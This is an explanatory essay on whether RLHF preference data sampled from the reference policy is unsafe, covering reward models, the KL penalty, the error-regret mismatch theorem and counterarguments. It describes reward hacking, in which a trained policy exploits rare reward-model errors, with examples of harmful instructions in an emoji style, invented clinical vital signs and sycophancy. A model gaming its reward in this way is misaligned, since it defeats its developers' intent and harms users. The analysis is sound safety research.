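# Whether sampling preference data from the reference policy makes RLHF unsafe

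## How preference data are sampled and what the KL penalty does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's comparisons of the models' answers. It was central to training InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and developers have used some version of it on most chat models since. It relies on the fact that people can usually pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. Developers collect many of these comparisons, fit a reward model that predicts them, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point.

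Suppose a chatbot answers questions about household chemicals with safety advice nearly every time, but about once in a million answers it gives working instructions for making a toxic gas. Its developers sample a hundred thousand pairs of answers from it and pay people to compare them. The labellers will very likely never see the instructions. The reward model can score any text, so it will still score the instructions if they come up later in training, but that score won't be based directly on any human judgement of them. If the score is too high, training makes the instructions more common, and only the KL penalty limits the increase. Whether sampling comparisons from the chatbot itself makes RLHF unsafe depends on a few quantities, most of which the standard pipeline produces.

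### From a prompt to a reward model

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the pipeline into three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y.

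Many treatments simplify the problem further by modeling it as a contextual bandit, in which the policy receives a prompt, picks one response, and gets a reward, and then the episode ends. Real models generate responses token by token, and real conversations run for many turns, but the bandit model treats each whole response as a single choice and each prompt as independent of the others. The problem can then be stated exactly using only the possible responses to each prompt, with their probabilities and rewards.

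The second stage collects preference data. In the formal set-up of *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), the developer draws two responses to the same prompt from π_ref and shows them to a judge, typically a person, who marks the better one. Liu and colleagues illustrate such a pair with an entry from PRISM, a public collection of feedback on many models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking for recent changes, and the user prefers it. (The two answers came from two different models, so even this textbook pair departs from the formal set-up.)

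To turn choices into numbers, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r(x, y), which nobody observes, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

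Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response wins 73% of comparisons if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, not absolute levels. The model is an idealisation. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people's preferences are sometimes circular and that different annotators want different things. The problem of rare responses would remain even if the model held perfectly.

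The reward model is commonly a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number, the learned reward r̂(x, y). Developers fit it by minimising the average of

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

over the n labelled pairs, where y_w is the winner of a pair and y_l the loser. The loss is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's. It amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

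### How much a rare response counts

Nothing in that formula mentions harm. A response enters the loss only by turning up in a pair, and sampling decides how often it does. For a single prompt, with both responses drawn independently from the reference policy, the expected loss is

Σ_y Σ_y′ π_ref(y | x) · π_ref(y′ | x) · ℓ(y, y′)

where ℓ(y, y′) is the expected loss on that particular pair, averaged over how judges would label it. Each pair carries the product of its two sampling probabilities as a weight. Let the harmful response have reference probability q. The pairs that contain it carry a total weight of 2q − q², or very nearly 2q.

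Suppose the reward model scores the harmful response ten points above every alternative, while judges would reject it every time. Each comparison involving it then has a loss of about 10, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. But if the reference policy produces the response with probability q = 10^-6, only about two in a million comparisons include it, so the average loss rises by only 0.00002. The gradient that would correct the score shrinks by the same factor of 2q. Testing the reward model on fresh pairs from the reference policy does not help much either. The response can lower accuracy by at most two parts in a million, and a test set of 1,000 pairs has a 0.2% chance of containing it.

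With unlimited data and a reward model that can score each response separately, minimizing the expected loss recovers the true reward (up to a constant) for every response with non-zero probability, however rare. A small weight in the loss therefore makes the learned reward wrong only when combined with another limitation, such as a finite dataset, training that stops early, or a network that cannot reduce its error on one response without increasing it on another.

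### Absent from the data, or present and outweighed

The finite dataset is the simplest of these. With n pairs there are 2n draws, and the chance that none of them is the harmful response is

(1 − q)^(2n) ≈ exp(−2nq)

For n = 100,000 this gives:

| Reference probability q | Expected appearances, 2nq | Chance of no appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| 10^-5 | 2 | 14% |
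| 10^-6 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10^-7 | 0.02 | 98% |

A response goes from almost certain to appear in the preference data to almost certain to be absent when its probability under the reference policy falls by only a few powers of ten. The developer needs about 1.5 million pairs to have a 95% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million response at least once.

These figures need two qualifications. First, q is an average over all the prompts in the dataset. If only one prompt in a thousand concerns household chemicals, and the chatbot gives the instructions once in a million answers to those prompts, then q is 10^-9 and the chance of missing them is 99.98%. Developers can raise q without changing the model by including more prompts that invite bad answers. Second, almost any particular string of several hundred words has a negligible probability, even if it is a good answer. No dataset can cover every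 such string, so a reward model always has to generalise. The calculation is informative when q is the probability of a whole kind of response that judges would rate similarly, such as any set of working instructions for the gas.

When the dataset contains no harmful responses, their scores do not appear in the loss. Two reward models that give the same scores to every response in the dataset therefore fit it equally well, even if they score the harmful instructions very differently. Which one the developer gets depends on how the network generalizes to responses outside the dataset.

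If a response appears once in the data and loses, that single label can in principle be enough to teach the reward model to score it low. A reward model that could score the response separately, and was trained until the loss stopped falling, would lower its score without limit because the response never wins a comparison. In practice, developers fit one network to all the pairs at once, often in one or a few passes, and judge it by average accuracy, which one pair in a hundred thousand hardly affects. The label may also be wrong. Collecting more pairs makes a missing response more likely to appear, but it doesn't increase the response's share of the loss. To do that, the developer has to sample the response more often or weight it more heavily. The formal argument against sampling from the reference policy needs only a reward model with low average error on the data, which is possible whether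 the response is missing or appears once.

### The penalty and the policy it produces

In the third stage the developer trains a new policy π to earn a high learned reward. Liu and colleagues explain why reward alone makes a poor target: the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without giving better answers. The usual remedy is to subtract a cost proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. For each prompt the objective becomes

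maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

where

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty; papers also write it as β, τ or 1/γ. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when the new policy often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, Lambert describes this penalty as the form of regularisation in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Trainers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the new policy and averaging the difference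 between their log-probabilities under the two policies, instead of computing the full sum.

The objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to reach it. Put both terms under one sum:

Σ_y π · r̂ − λ Σ_y π · log(π / π_ref) = −λ Σ_y π · log( π / (π_ref · exp(r̂/λ)) )

The quantity π_ref · exp(r̂/λ) would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its sum Z(x), divide by it, and name the result π_opt:

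π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Substituting this back turns the objective into λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

The new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by the exponential of its learned reward divided by λ, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that high-reward responses gain probability, but only relative to what they had under the reference policy. The rescaling cancels when two responses are compared, so their odds under the new policy are their old odds times exp(difference in learned reward / λ). This is convenient because the comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. A very large λ leaves the reference policy almost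 unchanged, while a very small one concentrates the new policy on the response with the highest score, provided the reference policy gives it some probability.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and all the chatbot's ordinary answers to the prompt have the same score. If the reward model mistakenly scores the gas instructions 0.5 higher, their odds rise by a factor of e^5, about 150, and they go from one answer in a million to one in about 6,700. If the error triples to 1.5 and λ stays the same, the factor becomes e^15, about 3.3 million, and the instructions make up 77% of the chatbot's answers. Nothing so far shows how often reward models make errors of that size, or whether training finds the response that exploits them.

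Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the explicit reward model. DPO solves the formula above for the reward, which gives r̂ = λ log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can put the expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The sampling problem carries over to DPO. Raheja and Pochhi note that its implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small and undefined where it is zero.

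### Regret, density ratios and coverage

To say how bad the outcome is, one needs a measure that uses the true reward and ignores the learned one. Let J(π) be the average true reward of policy π over the prompts. Its regret is

( J_max − J(π) ) / ( J_max − J_min )

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach. The best possible policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. If safety advice has a true reward of 1 and the gas instructions 0, regret on the chemicals prompt is just the probability of the instructions. It is one in a million for the reference policy, and 0.77 after training with the reward model whose lead was 1.5. Here training has made a nearly harmless chatbot much worse, by its makers' own standard.

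Theorists often use a different measure. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* compares the policy trained on the learned reward with the policy that the same procedure would produce from the true reward at the same λ. This isolates the effect of reward-model errors, because both policies are trained with the same penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A policy can therefore score well on this measure and still have regret caused by the penalty itself, when the penalty keeps it near a mediocre reference policy.

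Guarantees of small regret generally assume some degree of coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses that a given policy would produce. Raheja and Pochhi define global coverage by a bound C on the average of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) over policy π's own responses, where μ is the distribution the data came from. When μ is the reference policy, this fraction is the density ratio. Global coverage is demanding because the bound must hold for every possible policy, including the one that always gives the gas instructions. That policy's density ratio is 1/q, so C must be at least a million. Partial coverage requires the bound only for the optimal policy.

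A compromise is to require the condition only of policies within some KL distance of the reference policy, since the penalty should keep the trained policy nearby. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* adopts this local condition as an assumption. It has to be assumed because a policy can have a small KL divergence and still have a large density ratio. For example, a policy that gives the gas instructions in 1% of its answers and otherwise behaves like the reference policy has a density ratio of 10,000 on the instructions. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), because the large log-ratio counts in only one answer out of a hundred. How large the ratio can grow within a given KL distance still depends on how rare the response was under the reference policy.

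### Where actual comparisons come from

So far, the reference policy has been both the source of the responses being compared and the anchor for the KL penalty. In practice, these are often different models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, lists several possible sources for the losing response in a pair, including the same policy, an earlier checkpoint, a deliberately adversarial generator and human writers. It notes that this choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

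Leading companies mostly do not disclose how they collect preference data. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Practitioners widely assume that comparisons work best when they are "on-policy". Lambert explains that this term is used more loosely here than elsewhere in reinforcement learning, to mean that the responses come from the current family of models, not necessarily from the exact model in training. Vendors deliver human comparisons in batches over weeks, and Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of collection. A dataset built this way mixes samples from successive policies.

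Open recipes give a clearer view, and few of them match the formal set-up. The OLMo 2 1B preference mix from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) comes fairly close. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes its 378,301 pairs as built on-policy for Ai2's own fine-tuned model. Even here, "on-policy" probably has Lambert's looser sense, since *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on Ai2's next generation of models, says that the OLMo 2 pipeline relied on a diverse pool of models. Ai2's Tülu 3 took its answers from a pool of 22 models, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers, and the top-rated one became the winner.

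Olmo 3's preference data were further from the reference policy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs for the Instruct model, the winner came from Qwen3 32B, a capable Alibaba model, and the loser from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. No judge compared the two answers, and neither came from Olmo. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs, drawn from a pool of 23 open models in which Ai2 deliberately included weak ones. About a tenth of the prompts came from safety datasets, which raises the share of pairs in which a harmful answer could plausibly occur.

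NVIDIA's recipes keep a separate reward model and train it largely on outside data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA's public set of human comparisons), votes from Arena (a website where visitors compare anonymous models), and a synthetic safety blend. It then ran RLHF on 16 fresh responses per prompt from the model in training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same data. The 82,000 pairs used for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also include bad answers that the developers deliberately induced. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no comparisons for its reward model and instead downloaded an existing one, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score its policy's answers.

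These recipes sample preference data from a different distribution than the q in the formula for π_opt. A weak model in the pool may give a harmful answer a thousand times as often as the reference policy does. The dataset is then likely to include labelled examples of that answer, even though the KL penalty still depends on its low probability under the reference policy. Conversely, if the reference policy has a bad habit that none of the pool's models share, the dataset may contain no examples of it, however common it is in the policy's own answers. The KL penalty is also optional. Olmo 3's final reinforcement-learning stage has no KL term, and its developers report that removing the term did not lead to over-optimisation. Most rewards in that stage come from automatic checks of mathematics, code and instruction-following, and the rest come from a language-model judge.

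## The argument that sampling from the reference policy is unsafe

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang, Alessandro Abate, Patrick Forré, David Krueger and Joar Skalse turned the worry about rare responses into a theorem, which they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025 and summarised on the forum LessWrong. They start from ordinary supervised learning, where a classifier that does well on enough training examples will probably do well on new ones from the same distribution. Reward models lose this protection once developers optimise a policy against them, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly and its responses no longer follow the distribution on which the reward model was accurate. They call it *error-regret mismatch* when a reward model has low error on its data but the policy that is optimal under it still has high regret.

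Liu and colleagues describe the same problem as one of selection. Even if a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons, optimisation steers the policy towards the responses that the reward model overrates most, so average accuracy is the wrong measure.

### What makes a data distribution safe

Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model learns. The developer picks two tolerances in advance: ε, the largest average error that counts as low, and L, the smallest regret that counts as high. The penalty and its weight λ also stay fixed. A reward model has low error if

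E[ |r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)| ] / (r_max − r_min) ≤ ε, where (x, y) follows D

and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest true rewards. Each reward model has an optimal policy, the one that maximises learned reward minus the penalty. D is safe if, for every reward model with low error, that policy has regret below L. If even one low-error reward model leads to regret of L or more, D is unsafe.

Because the definition covers every reward model with low error on the data, the one a developer trains may be good even though the data are unsafe. But low error doesn't guarantee this, because a reward model that would lead to a bad policy can also have low error. Safety also depends on the tolerances, so the same dataset can be safe at one ε and unsafe at a larger one.

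The definition measures error in rewards, whereas RLHF measures error in predicted choices between pairs. Fluri and colleagues show that this difference has little effect on their negative results. A reward model with low error in its rewards also does well on many common training objectives, so the reward models that make a dataset unsafe would also predict comparisons well.

A policy with high regret can still leave people better off than they would be without it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticise theoretical work that measures policies against the best or worst achievable outcome, and cite Fluri and colleagues as an example of using the worst. They propose comparing a policy with what would happen if nobody deployed the system. For instance, a chatbot could have a regret of 0.2 because it gives the gas instructions in a fifth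 of its answers, or because it always gives slightly vague safety advice with a true reward of 0.8. Only the first is plainly worse than no chatbot. The verdict "unsafe" is most worrying when L is close to 1, since a policy with regret 0.9 must often give responses near the bottom of the scale.

### The theorem for RLHF

In the RLHF case the responses in D come from the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that such data are unsafe under two conditions. The reference policy must give every response a probability above zero, and every prompt must have at least one response that has low true reward and that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to produce. "Low" means below

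(1 − L) · (best reward for that prompt) + L · (worst reward for that prompt)

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and L = 0.9, any response with a true reward below 0.1 counts as bad. A stricter error tolerance ε excludes more reward models, so a bad response must be rarer for a reward model that overrates it to stay within the tolerance.

The argument requires the bad response to have non-zero probability under the reference policy because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives a response the reference policy never gives. The penalty would therefore rule out a bad response with a probability of exactly zero. Standard language models don't rule out any response this way, because their output layer gives every token, and therefore every string, a positive probability.

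The theorem holds for any distribution of prompts. Each prompt has its own rare bad response, and a single reward model can overrate all of them. The reward model's error is then small on every prompt and the policy's regret is high on every prompt, so the average error is small and the average regret is high whatever the mix of prompts. If developers include more questions about toxic gases, labellers will see more of the common kinds of harmful answer, but those questions also have rare bad answers.

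Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet the conditions, because the number of possible responses is enormous and models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of them. This seems right, since it is hard to think of a prompt that has no terrible and very improbable reply. But if nearly every language model meets the conditions, they can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Perversely, training the reference policy to give harmful answers less often lowers q, which makes its samples less safe by this definition even though the model behaves better.

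For reward learning in general, Fluri and colleagues show that data are unsafe if they give too little probability to the responses of some bad policy. Without a penalty, this can be any policy with regret of at least L whose responses make up less than ε of the data. With a penalty, they use the worst possible policy, and its responses must make up no more than ε/(1 + C) of the data, where C is a constant that depends on the task and the penalty. RLHF requires a separate theorem because the reference policy also sets the penalty. If a bad response is rarer under the reference policy, labellers see it less often, but the new policy is also penalised more for giving it, so C rises and the threshold ε/(1 + C) falls. The argument works only if the response's share of the data falls faster than the threshold.

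### One prompt with two answers

An example with one prompt and two possible answers shows that it does. Suppose the good answer has true reward 1, the bad answer has true reward 0, and the reference policy gives the bad answer with probability q. Suppose also that the reward model scores the good answer correctly but overrates the bad one, and let Δ = r̂(bad) − r̂(good).

By the formula for π_opt, the new policy gives the bad answer with a probability p that satisfies

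p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) · exp(Δ/λ)

Taking logarithms and solving for the lead gives

Δ = λ [ ln((1 − q)/q) + ln(p/(1 − p)) ]

The first logarithm brings the rare answer up to even odds, and the second takes it from even odds to probability p. To create a lead of Δ, the reward model must overestimate the bad answer's reward by 1 + Δ, because the bad answer is truly worse by 1. The bad answer makes up a fraction q of the data, so the expected error is q(1 + Δ). The regret is p.

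With λ = 0.1, q = 10^-6 and p = 0.9, the lead is 0.1 × (13.82 + 2.20) = 1.60. The expected error is 10^-6 × 2.60 = 2.6 × 10^-6, and the regret is 0.9. So a reward model with an average error below three millionths of the reward range can produce a chatbot that gives the bad answer nine times out of ten. The table gives the results for other values of q, with the same λ and p.

| Reference probability q | Lead needed, Δ | Expected reward error |
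|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 0.68 | 1.7 × 10^-2 |
| 10^-4 | 1.14 | 2.1 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-6 | 1.60 | 2.6 × 10^-6 |
| 10^-9 | 2.29 | 3.3 × 10^-9 |
| 10^-12 | 2.98 | 4.0 × 10^-12 |

Each time the bad answer becomes ten times rarer, the lead it needs grows by only 0.23, while its weight in the data falls tenfold. The lead grows with the logarithm of 1/q and the weight shrinks in proportion to q, so their product tends to zero.

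A stronger penalty delays this but doesn't prevent it. With λ = 1, the lead at q = 10^-6 has to be 16 instead of 1.6, but the expected error needed to produce it is still only 1.7 × 10^-5. For any fixed λ, a small enough q brings the error below any tolerance the developer chooses.

In the example with λ = 0.1, the new policy is about 12.1 nats away from the reference policy, so its penalty is 1.21. But it gains 1.44 in learned reward by giving the bad answer so often, which is more than the penalty, and the objective still favors it over the reference policy.

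The result is similar when measured by preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would choose the good answer over the bad one 73% of the time, but the faulty reward model predicts 17%. This mistake adds about 0.77 to the expected loss on a pair containing both answers. Only two pairs in a million contain both, so the average loss is 1.5 × 10^-6 above the best possible value.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same formula from a different problem, in which developers train a model against a cheap automated judge after correcting the judge with a limited number of expert labels. In the paper's simplified model, there is one good output and a set of bad ones with total probability q under the original model, and the judge overrates all the bad ones by the same margin. Bad outputs make up at least half of the trained model's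 responses once that margin reaches λ ln((1 − q)/q), which is the lead above with p set to one half. The judge's mean squared error on the original model's samples is proportional to q, so the judge appears well calibrated when q is small.

They also calculate how many labels it would take to repair the judge. If there are K equally likely bad outputs and each label corrects the score of only one output, any sampling method needs on the order of K log K labels. Sampling from the original model needs about 1/q times as many, because nearly all the labels go to the good output. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is a million times as many. The assumption that labels do not generalise is harsh, however, because a reward model is meant to apply what it learns from some responses to others.

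### Earlier doubts about the KL penalty

Researchers suspected that a KL penalty might not contain reward errors before the theorem was proved. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied rewards whose errors are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. It proved that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high learned reward at a KL divergence close to zero, while their true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. No penalty weight prevents this. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the true reward rise without limit.

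The mechanism behind the RLHF theorem does not require a heavy tail. For a given λ, one rare response with a lead of roughly λ ln(1/q) is enough, and that lead is finite and often modest. The damage can also be worse than in the cases Kwa and colleagues describe, where the trained policy remains about as good as the reference policy. The policy in the two-answer example is close to the worst possible.

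The lead a response needs still grows as the response becomes rarer, and some strings are extremely improbable. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that would get a high score from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best one scored 2.24, against 0.33 for typical answers from Llama 2-chat, an open chat model from Meta, but its log-probability under that chat model was about −1,340. By the formula above, making this string 90% of the model's output at λ = 0.1 would take a lead of about 134, roughly seventy times its actual lead. (Capping the reward model's scores would limit the lead directly.) The danger is therefore greatest for responses that are rare enough to be missing from the data but not nearly as rare as optimised gibberish, such as fluent answers of a kind that the reference policy seldom gives.

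### Harmful answers in a rare style

In the two-answer example, labellers may never see a harmful answer. Real labellers usually see some, and Fluri and colleagues give an example that allows for this. Users will ask a chatbot how to build a bomb, so its developers train the reward model to score refusals highly and penalise helpful answers. But a helpful answer can come in many styles. It could be in another language or have a cat emoji in place of every space. If the preference data contains plenty of harmful answers in plain English but hardly any in emoji style, the reward model can overrate the emoji version with almost no increase in its training error. A policy trained on that reward may then learn to explain bomb-making in emoji style.

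Some harmful style must be rare if there are many of them, because the probabilities of distinct styles cannot add up to more than 1. If there are a thousand, at least one has a probability of 0.001 or less. With enough styles, no data distribution is safe by the definition.

Good average scores for refusals do not rule this out. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give an exact criterion for when KL-penalised training makes a behaviour more common on a given prompt. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the criterion applies to any behaviour that a response either shows or does not. The behaviour becomes more common if the average of exp(r̂/λ) is higher over the reference policy's responses that show it than over those that don't. Shapira and colleagues warn that, because of the exponential, a few rare responses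 with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

By this criterion, RLHF can make a chatbot that almost always refuses the bomb question answer it most of the time. Suppose the reference policy refuses in 99% of its answers and complies in 1%, and that one compliant answer in 10,000 is in emoji style, so that q is again 10^-6. Suppose also that the reward model scores refusals 1, ordinary compliance 0 and emoji compliance 2.6. Compliant answers from the reference policy then have an average score of about 0.0003, and a refusal outscores a compliant answer 9,999 times out of 10,000. Yet with λ = 0.1, the exponential average is about 20 million for compliance and 22,000 for refusals, so after training roughly 90% of the chatbot's answers are bomb instructions in emoji style.

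A developer who checked the reward model's average score for each category of answer would find nothing wrong. But the arithmetic doesn't make such a sharp exception likely. A network that has learned to penalise bomb instructions in English may well also penalise them when there are emoji between the words.

### When the same data are safe

Fluri and colleagues also prove positive results for any D that gives every response to every prompt a probability above zero. Without a penalty, for any L above zero, there is an ε small enough to make D safe. With a penalty, they prove the same for L equal to the reference policy's own regret, provided the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised objective. Safety at this L means that training is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. Both results hold because, when every response has some weight in the average, the average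 error can approach zero only if the learned reward approaches the true reward everywhere, and the policy trained on it must eventually be good.

In the two-answer example, the new policy improves on the reference policy exactly when the reward model scores the good answer above the bad one. The smallest expected error that can prevent this is q, which results from raising the bad answer's score by 1. The data are therefore safe in this sense for any ε below q. If q is one in a million, the average error must be less than a millionth of the reward range.

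For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues give a general bound. On a single prompt it reduces to

ε < L · D_min / √2

where D_min is the probability of the least likely response in D. Any error tolerance below this value makes the data safe. (For tasks with many steps, the bound also has a factor for how much a policy can affect the total reward.) They show that nobody can improve the bound in general by more than a factor of √2, so the dependence on the least likely response is real and not just a weakness of the proof.

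This standard is practically impossible for a language model to meet. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens each, so the least likely response has a probability of at most 10^-500. Fluri and colleagues accept that more training could in principle make the error small enough, but they point out that this might take infeasibly long.

Without a penalty, a data distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. In the two-answer example, the inequalities require each answer to have a probability above ε, so sampling the bad answer more often would make the data safe. But in general the inequalities depend on the true reward, which the developer is still trying to learn, so nobody can compute them outside toy problems.

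### From a possible failure to an actual one

The theorem proves that a bad reward model with low error exists, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat both reward learning and policy optimisation as black boxes, note that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. They offer the result as a possible explanation for jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safety training, but only as "weak evidence" that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

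The paper also suggests that the biases of particular learning algorithms might avoid the worst cases, but adds that this does not appear to be so for standard RLHF. That second claim goes beyond what the theorem supports. The theorem accounts for two specific features of RLHF, the Bradley–Terry loss and the KL penalty. But it covers every reward model with a low loss, including many that no network would ever learn, and it assumes that training finds the exact optimum of the penalised objective. It leaves out how networks generalise to unseen responses and which responses a policy actually tries during training, and these are the biases most likely to matter. The theorem does show that low error on the reference policy's samples is not enough on its own to infer low regret after training.

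Two experiments by Dandapanthula and colleagues provide some evidence that the failure can occur with real models. In the first, a Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. It agreed with the user and got the question wrong only 3.1% of the time. The researchers then told a second copy of the model, acting as the judge, to reward agreement. Optimising against this judge with λ = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. They next drew 256 answers from the original model and used the true answers to correct the judge's scores for them. The error rate stayed above 33%, because about 97% of the labels had gone to answers that were already correct.

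This confirms the arithmetic on a real model's probabilities, but little else. The judge's flaw came from its instructions, each label corrected only the answer it was attached to, and the researchers calculated the final policy from the formula for π_opt instead of training it.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a small model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. A judge scored the notes for completeness. Its rubric gave credit for recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented ones. The researchers took eight notes from the original model, had a stronger model grade them in place of a physician, and used the grades to revise the rubric. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so there was an 88% chance that a sample of eight would include no such notes. After training with DPO against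 the revised judge, 19.8% of notes had three or more invented vital signs, and the stronger model's average quality rating had fallen from 0.651 to 0.563.

In this experiment, the model learned to exploit a flaw that samples from the original model had mostly failed to reveal. But the flaw came from a written rubric that rewarded the wrong thing, not from a reward model's guess about responses missing from its data. It also appeared in more than 1% of notes, so a few hundred labels would very probably have exposed it. The theorem's most troubling cases are thousands of times rarer. The experiment doesn't show whether a learned reward would make the necessary mistake in those cases, or whether training would ever reach it.

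## The argument that a KL penalty with bounded rewards is protection enough

A rare response becomes common only if its learned reward outweighs the penalty. In the two-answer example, the bad answer needed a reward lead of 1.60, and rarer answers needed larger leads. Defenders of the standard pipeline reply that real reward models give scores in a limited range. If no response can lead by more than some fixed amount, a response that is rare enough under the reference policy stays rare under the new one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the usual form of this argument, which is that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where developers trained the reward model.

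Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) made the argument precise in *The Importance of Online Data*. They wanted to explain why RLHF often works better than DPO when both start from the same preference data, and their answer is also relevant to whether that data is safe.

### How bounded rewards limit drift

Suppose every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′. Song and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises the penalised objective then satisfies

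KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/λ

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) contains a short proof of a slightly sharper bound. The reference policy pays no penalty, so its penalised score is just its average learned reward. The optimal policy must do at least as well:

E_opt[r̂] − λ · KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂]

Rearranging shows that the KL divergence is at most the gain in learned reward divided by λ. With bounded scores, that gain cannot exceed 2R′. In the two-answer example, the gain was 1.44 and λ was 0.1, so the divergence could be at most 14.4 nats, and it was 12.1. The bound applies to the exact optimum, and a policy in training can overshoot it if training runs too long.

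### From limited drift to limited loss

The second step uses the local form of coverage, which limits the density ratio only for policies within some KL distance of the reference policy. Song and colleagues set that distance to 2R′/λ, so the trained policy always falls within it. Let C be the largest density ratio of any policy within that distance, and let ε_r be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. They prove that the trained policy's penalised true reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times C√ε_r.

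The proof uses a change of measure, which rewrites an average over one distribution as a weighted average over another. The reward model's error on response y is d(y) = r(y) − r̂(y), and π* is the policy that is best under the true reward and the same penalty.

1. The trained policy is optimal for the learned reward, so π* cannot beat it there. Any advantage of π* under the true reward must come from the errors, and is at most E[d(y₁) − d(y₂)], with y₁ drawn from π* and y₂ from the trained policy.
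2. An average is never larger than the square root of the average square, so the shortfall is at most √E[(d(y₁) − d(y₂))²].
3. Averaging over a policy's responses is the same as averaging over the reference policy's responses with each one weighted by its density ratio. Both ratios are at most C, so the average square is at most C² times its value on pairs from the reference policy. Low error on the preference data makes that value small.

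The argument needs only differences in error between two responses, which suits comparison data well. It also does without global coverage.

### Why DPO lacks this protection

DPO has the same objective in theory, but Song and colleagues construct a case in which it offers no guarantee. There are three responses, and the reference policy gives only the first two. Suppose the reward implied by the DPO policy is too low by the same small amount δ on both of them. The policy then gives each one e^(−δ/λ) times its correct probability. The correct probabilities add up to 1, so the remaining probability, 1 − e^(−δ/λ), goes to the third response.

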